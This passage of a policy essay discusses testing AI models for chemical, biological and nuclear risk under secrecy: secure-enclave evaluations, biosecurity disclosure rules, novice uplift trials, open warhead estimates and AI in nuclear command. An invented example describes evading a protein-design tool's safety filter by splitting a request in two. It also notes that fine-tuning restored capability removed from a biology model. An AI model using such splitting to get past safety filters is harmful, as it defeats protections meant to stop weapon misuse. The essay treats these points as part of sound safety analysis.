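The test has gaps even as evidence about the method, most of which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals*. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was too hard to rewrite with approved operations, but it accepted the arrangement anyway. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the report on what software was running, so AVERI had to place considerable trust in the company from which it was hiding its prompts. The 2024 pilot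 ran on a neutral cloud, Microsoft's, but had nothing secret to protect. A trial with real secrets on a neutral cloud would be more convincing.

The method also has to scale up, because the 2026 trial used a single processor and the largest models need many. When processors exchange data, the timing of their messages can reveal something about the model even if the content is encrypted. Researchers have also broken the security of earlier generations of enclaves.

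### What enclaves could add to classified testing

For CBRN work, an enclave could ease developers' worries about stolen weights and about officials using a test model in real operations. The weights would stay encrypted, and officials could run only code that the developer had approved. The agency could also hide its questions from the developer. With an enclave, NNSA and Anthropic might have tested their nuclear classifier on real data from both sides instead of invented prompts.

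Encrypting a computer's memory does not change what is classified, so officials could not upload secret questions to a commercial cloud on that basis alone. They would still need a facility approved for such material. The developer would also have to approve test code, even though the agency might not want the developer to read all of it.

| Method | Most realistic public trial described here | Use on AI and CBRN questions |
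|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Plutonium samples at a British nuclear site | None; it inspects objects |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | Metal cubes in a laboratory | None; it inspects objects |
| Hashed benchmark | None found | A proposal |
| Secure enclave | A Google model and reserved prompts | Unclassified hazard prompts in 2026; no public classified test |

### Agreeing on what to prove

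All these methods verify a claim defined beforehand. A green light confirms that a container holds plutonium above a certain ratio, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead or that the host has no other warheads hidden elsewhere. The zero-knowledge test goes further, but it proves only that one item matches another.

An AI test has a problem similar to that of the reference warhead. An enclave can prove that a particular program ran a particular set of prompts on the model the developer loaded. But the evaluator cannot see the weights, so the developer might have loaded a weaker model than the one it sells. One solution would be to record a hash of the tested weights and require the developer to prove that its public service uses the same weights. Verifying the public service would be a much larger task than verifying one test.

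Choosing which claim to prove is slow, and cryptography cannot do it. Trask and colleagues found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, as reaching agreement had been in the 2024 pilot. In Britain, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts from government, companies and civil society on how outsiders should get access to models in the first place (*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

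Partners could save themselves trouble by writing the claim in one sentence before they build anything. An enclave can help to prove that "the model gave a harmful answer to fewer than 2 per cent of these 1,000 prompts", provided that both sides agree on who decides what is harmful. It cannot help to prove a broader claim such as "the model does not help people make chemical weapons", because no set of prompts settles it. Testing that claim would require an uplift study, and practitioners and AI researchers would have to agree on which tasks to include.

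## Biological risk, where most dangerous knowledge is unclassified

Uplift studies have gone furthest in biology, partly because researchers can run them without a security clearance. No American law makes biological knowledge secret from the moment someone produces it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon data. Universities, hospitals and drug companies produce most knowledge about dangerous microbes, and they publish it because others need it to make vaccines and treatments. Researchers, journals and companies therefore usually decide whether to withhold a finding, and few of them can see the intelligence on who might misuse it.

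*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group built a crude laboratory but never used what it grew in an attack. The case shows that published methods can encourage terrorists, but it is weaker evidence that those methods would have been enough for an attack, because the programme did not get that far.

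### Information hazards and the H5N1 papers

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, doctors need to know if a vaccine fails against one strain of a disease, but a paper reporting this might also interest an attacker. Almost any fact could help someone do harm, so Atanda and colleagues focus on information that a person could misuse with little or no modification to cause broad and serious damage.

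Journals had thought about this problem well before AI. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that in February 2003, a group of 32 journal editors urged their colleagues to set up reviews for security-sensitive papers.

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained similar results. The US government had funded both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

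US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse, to review the drafts. In December the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish only if the authors removed the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over either journal. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, people with a legitimate need to know were still supposed to get the details.

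In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which eventually lasted about a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised drafts, which included more detail on how easily the viruses spread, and the board recommended publishing both in full.

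The board now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. Board member Ken Berns gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international system for passing the removed details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required him to get an export licence for the manuscript.

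Nobody can say which reason mattered more. The board might have changed its mind because of the revised drafts even if an agency had agreed to handle the details. But its original recommendation could not work without such an agency, so the dispute is weak evidence against redaction itself.

After the dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give risky papers extra review. A member of the original advisory board told a National Academies meeting that the society had asked authors for changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds. This might be because very dangerous papers are rare, their authors do not submit them, or the reviewers are lenient.

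### The American rules on dangerous experiments

The rules on experiments are stricter than those on publication. Anyone in the United States who keeps microbes or toxins from the federal "select agent" list must register, and the FBI checks the people who will have access, regardless of who pays for the research.

Other rules apply mainly to federally funded research. A policy issued in May 2024 covers work with listed agents if scientists can reasonably expect dangerous results, such as a microbe that is more harmful or harder to detect, and work likely to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that gives a pathogen dangerous new abilities. He also directed the White House science office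 to revise or replace the 2024 policy by early September 2025. In October 2025, Atanda and colleagues treated the order as the policy in force, after six earlier policy documents since 2012. Researchers should ask their funder which policy now governs their grant.

These rules barely cover AI. A researcher who discovers that a biology model gives dangerous advice has usually done no work with microbes, so most of the rules don't apply, and the researcher's own institution has to decide what to publish.

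### The RAND framework, applied to an invented finding

The Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organisation RAND, wrote its disclosure framework for such decisions. Researchers fill in forms about what their project might reveal, and the organisation's leaders decide what to do.

Suppose a team is studying GreenFold, an invented AI tool that designs proteins for laundry detergent. GreenFold has a filter that should refuse any design on a watch list. The team tests the filter with a practice list of harmless jellyfish proteins and finds that users can get past it by splitting one request into two. This reveals nothing about dangerous biology, but the trick might work on another tool whose list is real. Under the framework, the team would proceed as follows:

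1. While writing the proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form that usually takes less than 30 minutes. It opens by asking whether the project is likely to discover, create or amplify an information hazard. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the other questions about hazards. The GreenFold researcher answers "maybe", then describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how to limit it, and the benefits of the work.
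2. The leaders decide whether to approve the project. For hard cases they can call in a review group that includes outside experts. They approve this one on condition that the team uses only the practice list.
3. Within eight weeks of the start, and before the project is half finished, the team completes a longer form with 16 questions. It scores four answers about the likelihood of misuse and four about the consequences, each from 1 to 5. Suppose the likelihood scores are 3, 4, 3 and 2, which average 3, and the consequence scores are 2, 2, 3 and 1, which average 2.
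4. The team converts these averages into "anchored" scores and looks them up in a table with five rows and five columns. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the finding falls into the intermediate risk group.
5. For intermediate risk, the framework recommends continuing the research and publishing the results without hazardous details. The team would report how often the filter failed but leave out how to split a request.
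6. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again in case the work has produced something unexpected. If GreenFold's maker has repaired the filter by then, the leaders may let the team publish the trick as well.

A low-risk project needs no restrictions. The organisation shares the results of a high-risk project only with selected people who need them, and it does not carry out critical-risk projects.

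The forms make researchers think about publication before they have a result they are eager to publish, but the scores are crude. Suppose misuse of either of two findings would harm a million people, and the chance of misuse is 0.01 per cent for the first and 1 per cent for the second. Both findings get the lowest likelihood score, although the expected harm is 100 people for the first and 10,000 for the second. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend calculating the expected harm directly for unlikely but very serious events.

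Researchers also score their own work, which they have an interest in publishing. Outside reviewers can be too cautious. At a meeting recorded by the National Academies, Diggans, of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, said that his company and Microsoft had a report on a pilot project reviewed before release. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, and the most cautious could have too much influence, because authors tend to keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. A majority vote with written reasons would reduce this problem, but it could sometimes overrule the only reviewer who has seen the danger.

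### Tiered access

When a paper omits its method, someone has to decide who may see that method, and no agency would take on that job in 2012. Tiered access is a way of organising the job in which the public gets the main findings, researchers who pass a check get more of the data, and a small group gets the details most useful to an attacker.

Microsoft scientists used this approach after discovering in 2023 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA manufacturers use to check orders missed many of the redesigned versions. They told the manufacturers and software makers privately and helped them improve the software before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and vets people who request them.

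A body like this can admit a foreign scientist who could not get an American clearance. Its protection is weaker, though, because a recipient who leaks the data breaks an agreement rather than a secrecy law. Someone also has to pay for the checks for as long as the information stays dangerous.

Tiered access works only if it starts before release, and many AI tools for biology are already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 advanced tools closely, and 61.5 per cent of the ones they considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The surveyors found no link between how open a tool was and how easily someone could misuse it, so developers do not seem to have been restricting the riskier ones.

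Leaving dangerous data out of a model's training set offers limited protection. Chan and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest part of the missing ability.

### Harmless substitutes and the 2026 laboratory trial

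Researchers can also avoid creating an information hazard by studying a harmless task that requires similar skills. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A high score on a written test does not show whether a beginner with the same model could do the work by hand, so researchers used a harmless task to find out.

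*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked four hours a day in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

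Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing particles of a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

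Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Other measures favoured the AI group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, although chance could explain that gap. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

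The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect. It cannot be used to estimate what the much stronger models released since then can do.

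Participants' habits may also have limited how much the models helped. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who have since become used to asking AI for practical help might get more out of the same models.

The substitute tasks left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and the DNA task was easier than real work of that kind. They also did not have to worry about infection, produce a large quantity or hide from the police. These omissions make a real attempt harder than the trial. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, a trained accomplice and a newer model, so nobody can say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger.

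A military biodefence specialist could advise on whether a harmless substitute task resembles the real one. That advice can be sensitive, because confirming that the substitute matches the hardest step in making a weapon would reveal which step that is. Researchers could instead send the specialist several tasks and ask only which are acceptable to publish.

An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. The board was not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make some of the models involved.

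### Newer trials

No trial of novices doing laboratory work with 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues cite three earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, which they describe as very small, short or both. In one, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos gave ten employees without laboratory experience a harmless task with bacteria and let some of them use OpenAI's o1. The results favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

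Researchers have tested newer models mainly through written exercises. In a study led by researchers at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios, using either a model or ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and a repeat test no longer showed it after the developers added safeguards.

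In biology, Gupta and colleagues found that the model did not help people enough to meet their definition, but that definition was strict. The model had to raise grades by at least a tenth of the scale both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a smaller test. A few novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion is too strong because the sample was small and included one extreme result, and comparing two models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory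 trials for its more capable models.

Tests on computer-based tasks show larger effects. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also cite critics who think hands-on skill is less of a barrier than most researchers assume, because current models can give accurate guidance for making a virus from purchased DNA. Such guidance is worrying, but the critics would need to test beginners following it to show that it can make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

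A larger trial with current models would be worth its cost, particularly if it included people with some biological training, who can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The results could also change views of the overall risk. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift.

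### Where secret information matters

A laboratory trial can measure whether beginners could carry out a task, but not whether anyone is trying to. Intelligence agencies may know that a particular group is recruiting trained biologists, in which case a trial with novices tests the wrong people. AI companies may have related evidence from suspicious conversations with users they cannot identify.

Practitioners can contribute some of this knowledge without disclosing secrets. Some of the graders in the Amazon study were practitioners, typically with ten or more years in military, intelligence or police work on terrorism or organised crime. They estimated whether security forces would catch the attacker at each stage, which a biologist could not have judged.

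The State Department has said publicly for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, but has published little of its evidence. The Soviet Union hid a very large programme behind civilian institutes, and Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Chan and colleagues expect AI to add proportionally less to a state's abilities than to a novice's, because the state already has experts. But they warn that a small improvement could matter more when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Trials with students provide almost no information about how much such an improvement would help a state.

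Defence agencies also run their own threat studies. In Project Bacchus, around 1999 and 2000, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a team buy commercial equipment and build a small plant in Nevada that could have grown germs for a weapon. The team produced only harmless bacteria. The project tested the purchasing and construction that the 2025 trial left out. *The New York Times* revealed the project to the public in 2001.

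Secrecy about this kind of work can make other countries suspect a treaty violation, a problem that most secret military research does not have. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows defensive work, and other countries cannot easily tell a secret defensive study from preparations for an attack. The agency could have reduced suspicion by announcing the purpose of the work and the use of harmless bacteria while keeping the list of suppliers secret.

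### Getting a warning to the people who can act on it

Rebecca Hersman, who once directed the same agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that for biological risks, unlike cyber threats, "pre-established mechanisms for government-industry information sharing do not exist".

| Need | Cyber threats | Biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| Telling someone who can fix a weakness | Software makers, often with an agreed deadline for publication | AI developers and DNA manufacturers, without a common procedure |
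| A public list of known weaknesses | Yes | No, and a detailed one would be an information hazard |
| Sharing between companies | Centres for individual industries | The Frontier Model Forum, and a biotechnology centre concerned mainly with cyberattacks |
| Reporting a suspected attacker | FBI | FBI, which has staff for weapons of mass destruction in its field offices |
| Legal protection for companies that share | A 2015 law created it | No close equivalent |
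| Time needed for a fix | Often days or weeks | Weeks for software, but often years for a vaccine |

Hersman's claim is too broad. DNA manufacturers have federal guidance on reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, and the government's model-testing centre can bring in biologists from several agencies. Microsoft's private warning to the DNA industry also worked, but its scientists had to arrange much of that process themselves, and a student who made the same discovery would probably not have known whom to call. She is right that companies and agencies have no standing way to exchange classified intelligence about biological misuse, which is the most important gap.

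She proposes a centre with secure rooms and computers, a small core of cleared staff from both sides, and less secret versions of intelligence reports for everyone else. Companies would pass on suspicious patterns and dangerous model answers, but not records that identify users. In return, the government could not use this information to punish the companies.

The plan has two problems. First, Hersman wants to keep the centre separate from law enforcement, but if a company reports someone who seems to be planning an attack, the police will need to know who that person is. The rules would have to allow for such emergencies without exposing every company that reports a worrying answer. Second, the centre would mainly serve large American AI companies, although many biological findings come from universities and scientists who are not US citizens. An unclassified office that took reports from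 anyone would help them more and would probably be quicker to set up.

For now, a civilian with a finding like the GreenFold one should first contact the tool's maker, describe the problem in general terms, and ask for a secure way to send the details. If several companies have the same weakness, the Frontier Model Forum or the Geneva non-profit may be able to reach them all at once. Anyone with evidence that a particular person may be planning an attack should go straight to the police.

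Telling the government about a general weakness requires more care. One member of RAND's expert panel warned that it is very difficult to control where information goes once an agency has it, even if the sender asks for need-to-know limits. An anonymous biosecurity expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* says that researchers on government contracts may have to classify a new weakness as soon as they discover it, and wants guidelines for researchers outside government, who have no such rules. A researcher can start with a one-page summary that leaves out the method, and ask who will read the details, how the agency will store them, and whether it will object to later publication. The agency may not answer, so the researcher should also tell the tool's maker and set a date for deciding what to publish.

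## Replacing secret figures with open estimates and ranges

An analyst who cannot see a secret number may be able to estimate it from public evidence or calculate it from physics. If neither is possible, the conclusion may still be the same for every plausible value. If it isn't, the analyst can state which value would change the conclusion and let someone with a clearance check.

### Counting warheads from public evidence

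The Nuclear Notebook is a column on the size of nuclear arsenals that has appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* since 1987. Four researchers at the Federation of American Scientists now write it. They use commercial satellite images, the work of journalists and other analysts, and government publications such as budgets and treaty data. They check each figure against several sources and talk privately with officials when they can.

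In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. Much of an estimate like this starts with launchers, because satellites can photograph missile bases and silos. The researchers then have to judge how many launchers hold a missile, how many of those missiles have a nuclear role, and how many warheads each one carries. The last two are rarely clear from photographs. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

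China's new silos are the hardest part of the warhead count. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). One hundred missiles would need 100 warheads if each carried one, and 300 if each carried three. China may also not have made all of those warheads yet.

The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 600s". Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce that figure from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, their total would be about 460. They settled on 620 by assuming that China has already produced warheads for missiles it is still fielding. Their total agrees with the Pentagon's partly because they took the Pentagon's figure into account, so the two estimates are not independent.

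The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, but Kristensen and Korda write its chapter on nuclear forces too. They warn in the Notebook that reports that build on each other's estimates can create an "echo chamber".

Analysts can also check a warhead count against the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has produced. SIPRI uses this amount only as an upper limit, because governments keep some material in reserve and use different quantities in different designs. People who assume that Israel has turned all its material into weapons often arrive at 200 to 400 warheads, while SIPRI's estimate is below 100. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled about 60, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

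An upper limit can be used to test forecasts. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, apparently by extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. China's known fissile material would probably support about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Anyone who expects many more than that should be able to point to new production, such as plutonium from the two reactors China is building in Fujian province.

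Official claims need checking as well. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that Russia had "up to 2,000" non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are mostly shorter-range, and officials kept repeating the number. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000, so people who quoted 2,000 were presenting the top of a range as an estimate. SIPRI suggests the true figure might be nearer 1,500.

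Kristensen and colleagues are more confident in their figures for China than in those for Pakistan, India, Israel or North Korea, but less confident than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain or France. The American estimate is the easiest to check. When the government released a total of 3,748 warheads in 2024, the estimate was only 40 too low. The National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative think tank, argues that the Federation understated China's progress in warhead technology. If China can make smaller warheads than the Federation assumes, its missiles might carry more of them.

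Open estimates will probably become less certain. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France stopped early this year. The New START treaty, which had produced data on American and Russian forces, expired in February. For many questions, though, a rough count is enough. In March the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while SIPRI's estimate was 4,400. A study of whether Russia could destroy every large American city would have the same result with either number.

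### Calculating from known physics

Nobody needs a government source for a figure that depends only on the laws of nature. When a ballistic missile's engines stop, it follows part of an ellipse around the centre of the Earth, much as a satellite would. On the path that needs the least energy, the flight time *t* depends on the distance to the target and not on the missile's weight or warhead:

*t* = √(*a*³ / *GM*) × (π − *β* + sin *β*)

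Here *a* is half the length of the ellipse, *GM* is the strength of the Earth's gravity (398,600 km³/s²), and *β* is an angle, in radians, calculated from the distance. For a target 2,000 km away, *a* is about 3,680 km and *β* is about 2.05. The square root is 354 seconds and the bracket is 1.98, so the flight takes about 12 minutes. The same calculation gives 28 minutes for 8,000 km and 32 minutes for 10,000 km, close to the half-hour that public sources usually give for a missile flight between Russia and the United States.

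The formula cannot show how close to the coast a submarine would be when it fired, or whether the missile would take a flatter, faster path. An analyst has to get the distance from other evidence or try several distances.

Errors in measurement can also produce larger errors in an estimate. G. I. Taylor calculated the energy of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph, using a formula in which energy rises with the fifth power of the fireball's radius. Overestimating the radius by 10 per cent would make the energy estimate about 61 per cent too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

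### How long a leader would have to decide

Bounding analysis tests whether a conclusion holds across the whole plausible range of an unknown figure. The analyst writes down the conclusion, uses public evidence to choose a range for each unknown, and works out the most and least favourable combinations. War-game designers do something similar when they try several generic figures in place of a secret one.

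Suppose someone claims that AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would give a leader enough time for an unhurried decision after a warning of attack. The leader wants to be able to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The following figures are illustrative, not real values:

- Satellites detect the launch in 1 to 3 minutes.
- Officers assess the warning in 3 to 8 minutes.
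- Sending the orders and launching the missiles takes 5 to 10 minutes.

The leader has the remaining flight time. For a 30-minute flight, the slowest case leaves 30 − 3 − 8 − 10 = 9 minutes and the fastest leaves 30 − 1 − 3 − 5 = 21 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take 12 minutes.

| Flight time | Minutes left if officers assess the warning | Minutes left if AI cuts assessment to zero |
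|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9 to 21 | 17 to 24 |
| 12 minutes | −9 to 3 | −1 to 6 |

A negative number means the attack would destroy the land-based missiles before they could launch, even if the leader decided instantly. The country could still retaliate with submarines at sea.

On the short flight, the leader has under 10 minutes in every combination, even if AI makes the assessment instantaneous. No secret value within these ranges could change that, so the claim about an unhurried decision fails for short flights. But whether the leader has any time at all depends on the secret values. On the long flight, the leader might have more than 10 minutes even without AI.

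### Checking the ranges against published timelines

The result is only as good as the ranges, so an analyst should compare them with published accounts. One is a timeline from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for land-based missiles. Blair had also written a highly classified analysis of nuclear command systems, according to *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018), so his timeline draws on the judgement of someone who had seen secret material.

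*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes a Russian attack minute by minute. A satellite detects the launch after one minute, and warning teams report how confident they are by minute 4. Staff then reach the president and advisers and finish briefing them by minute 10. The president deliberates until minute 17. Launch crews receive and verify the order by minute 22, and the last U.S. land-based missile leaves by minute 27, when the first Russian warheads may arrive.

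The president therefore has seven minutes. Two years earlier, Blair had put the limit at 10 minutes, according to The Japan Times (2017). Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes". Two of these three published figures fall below the illustrative range of 9 to 21 minutes for the long flight.

Blair's timeline suggests why. It includes six minutes for reaching and briefing the president, a step missing from the illustrative calculation, and allows for warheads that arrive after 27 minutes instead of 30. Adding a briefing step of 1 to 6 minutes changes the range for the long flight to 3 to 20 minutes, which includes Blair's figures and the top of Lewis's range. For the short flight, the range becomes −15 to 2 minutes with human assessment and −7 to 5 minutes with instant assessment, so the conclusion about short flights still holds.

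The published figures for launching missiles need similar care because they do not all measure the same thing. War on the Rocks, a defence website, gives a launch sequence of at least five minutes. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, gives two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarine missiles. Blair's figure is ten minutes from the president's decision to the last launch, including five in which the land-based missiles leave one after another.

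The missing step also matters for judging how much time AI could save. In Blair's account, the initial assessment takes only three minutes, so a tool that sped it up would save three minutes at most. A quicker way to reach and brief the president could save up to six. If Blair's proportions are roughly right, better communications would help more than a faster assessment. But the steps may overlap. In his timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is deliberating, so subtracting the length of every step from the total can understate the time available.

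Saving time on assessment can also make a warning less reliable. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because the tape imitated what the sensors would show. People had to look beyond that data to find the mistake. If an AI left no time for this check, the leader would have more minutes to decide but might not learn that the alarm was false.

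### Stating which secret fact would change the answer

When a result depends on a classified quantity, a paper is more useful if it names the quantity, the value at which the conclusion changes, and what should follow if the true figure is above or below that value. Analysts often end a paper by writing only that the result "depends on classified information", which gives a cleared reader nothing to check.

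Suppose an adviser thinks a leader needs at least three minutes to make a meaningful choice. On a 12-minute flight with instant AI assessment, that leaves at most nine minutes for the other steps. The adviser could write: "If detection, briefing and sending orders together take more than nine minutes, faster assessment cannot provide enough time on this flight, and the money would be better spent on protecting the missiles. If they take nine minutes or less, the tool is worth testing further."

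A cleared official can compare the real total with nine and follow the right recommendation without replying to the adviser. A few replies could give away the total, just as an officer's answers can at a meeting. The adviser therefore has to accept that they may never learn which recommendation applied.

Congress used a similar division when it ordered a study of how to give the president more time for nuclear decisions. It required an unclassified report but allowed a classified annex. The Institute for Defense Analyses produced the report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). The executive summary describes the shortest decisions as taking "a number of minutes" without giving the number.

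Several of their recommendations do not depend on exactly how long the president would have to decide. They advise making nuclear forces and command systems better able to survive an attack, which would reduce the pressure to launch quickly whether the president had three minutes or 13. They also suggest better displays of critical information. The value of those displays depends more on the restricted figures, because a tool that takes two minutes to read is of little use to someone with three minutes to decide.

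### How studies of AI in nuclear systems handle what they cannot know

Researchers without access to secrets disagree about how much is publicly known about AI in NC3. Lin, a Stanford scholar, writes that nobody outside government knows how any specific country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that simpler forms of AI are already in use in areas such as early-warning sensors. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI contributes to many command systems, but only assume that its main role is in support work such as maintenance and training. These statements are compatible if Lin means specific systems and the others mean general practice. Still, anyone whose argument depends on AI's present role should say which parts of that role are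 assumptions.

*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper Jill Hruby co-wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, deals with secrecy by sorting AI by its function. It rates using AI to make communications more reliable or to support decisions as "relatively low risk", although both uses need more research. It rates automated retaliation, in which a system would launch weapons by itself, as highly risky and recommends that governments avoid it. This sorting requires no secret figures, but it treats everything in a category as about equally dangerous.

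Lin uses criteria that anyone can apply to a proposed system. A use of AI is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if companies already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output. The risk is also lower if people can compare the output with a known right answer, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if someone can limit the damage when it fails. Lin does not combine these into a score, because they measure different things.

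A tool for assessing missile warnings meets few of these criteria if the missile's flight takes 12 minutes. A mistake could start a nuclear war, and people would have at most a few minutes to review the output. Nobody could be certain whether the tool was right until warheads landed or failed to arrive. These problems remain for any plausible value of the secret figures. A tool that predicts when a missile part will fail meets the criteria much better, since a mechanic can inspect the part.

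The Federation's memo proposes a common method for testing how often a model invents false content, how far operators defer to it, and how well it resists attack. Because realistic tests would need sensitive military data and operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, the memo assigns the work to Strategic Command, NNSA and two Pentagon technology offices. This is sensible, but the public might never learn the results, just as it has not learned the results of the classified tests of AI models.

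The clearest disagreement is over decision support. NTI's paper puts it in the low-risk group, while the Federation's memo puts it among the uses with "significantly higher stakes". Lin thinks AI is less suited to recommending courses of action than to tasks with a measurable best answer, such as planning a cruise missile's route in advance. The disagreement may be partly because the term covers every step in Austin Long's progression from the president's binder to software that recommends a course of action. The Federation is also concerned about generative AI, which can produce false content that sounds confident. Researchers could settle some of the disagreement by specifying exactly what a decision-support tool shows the leader.

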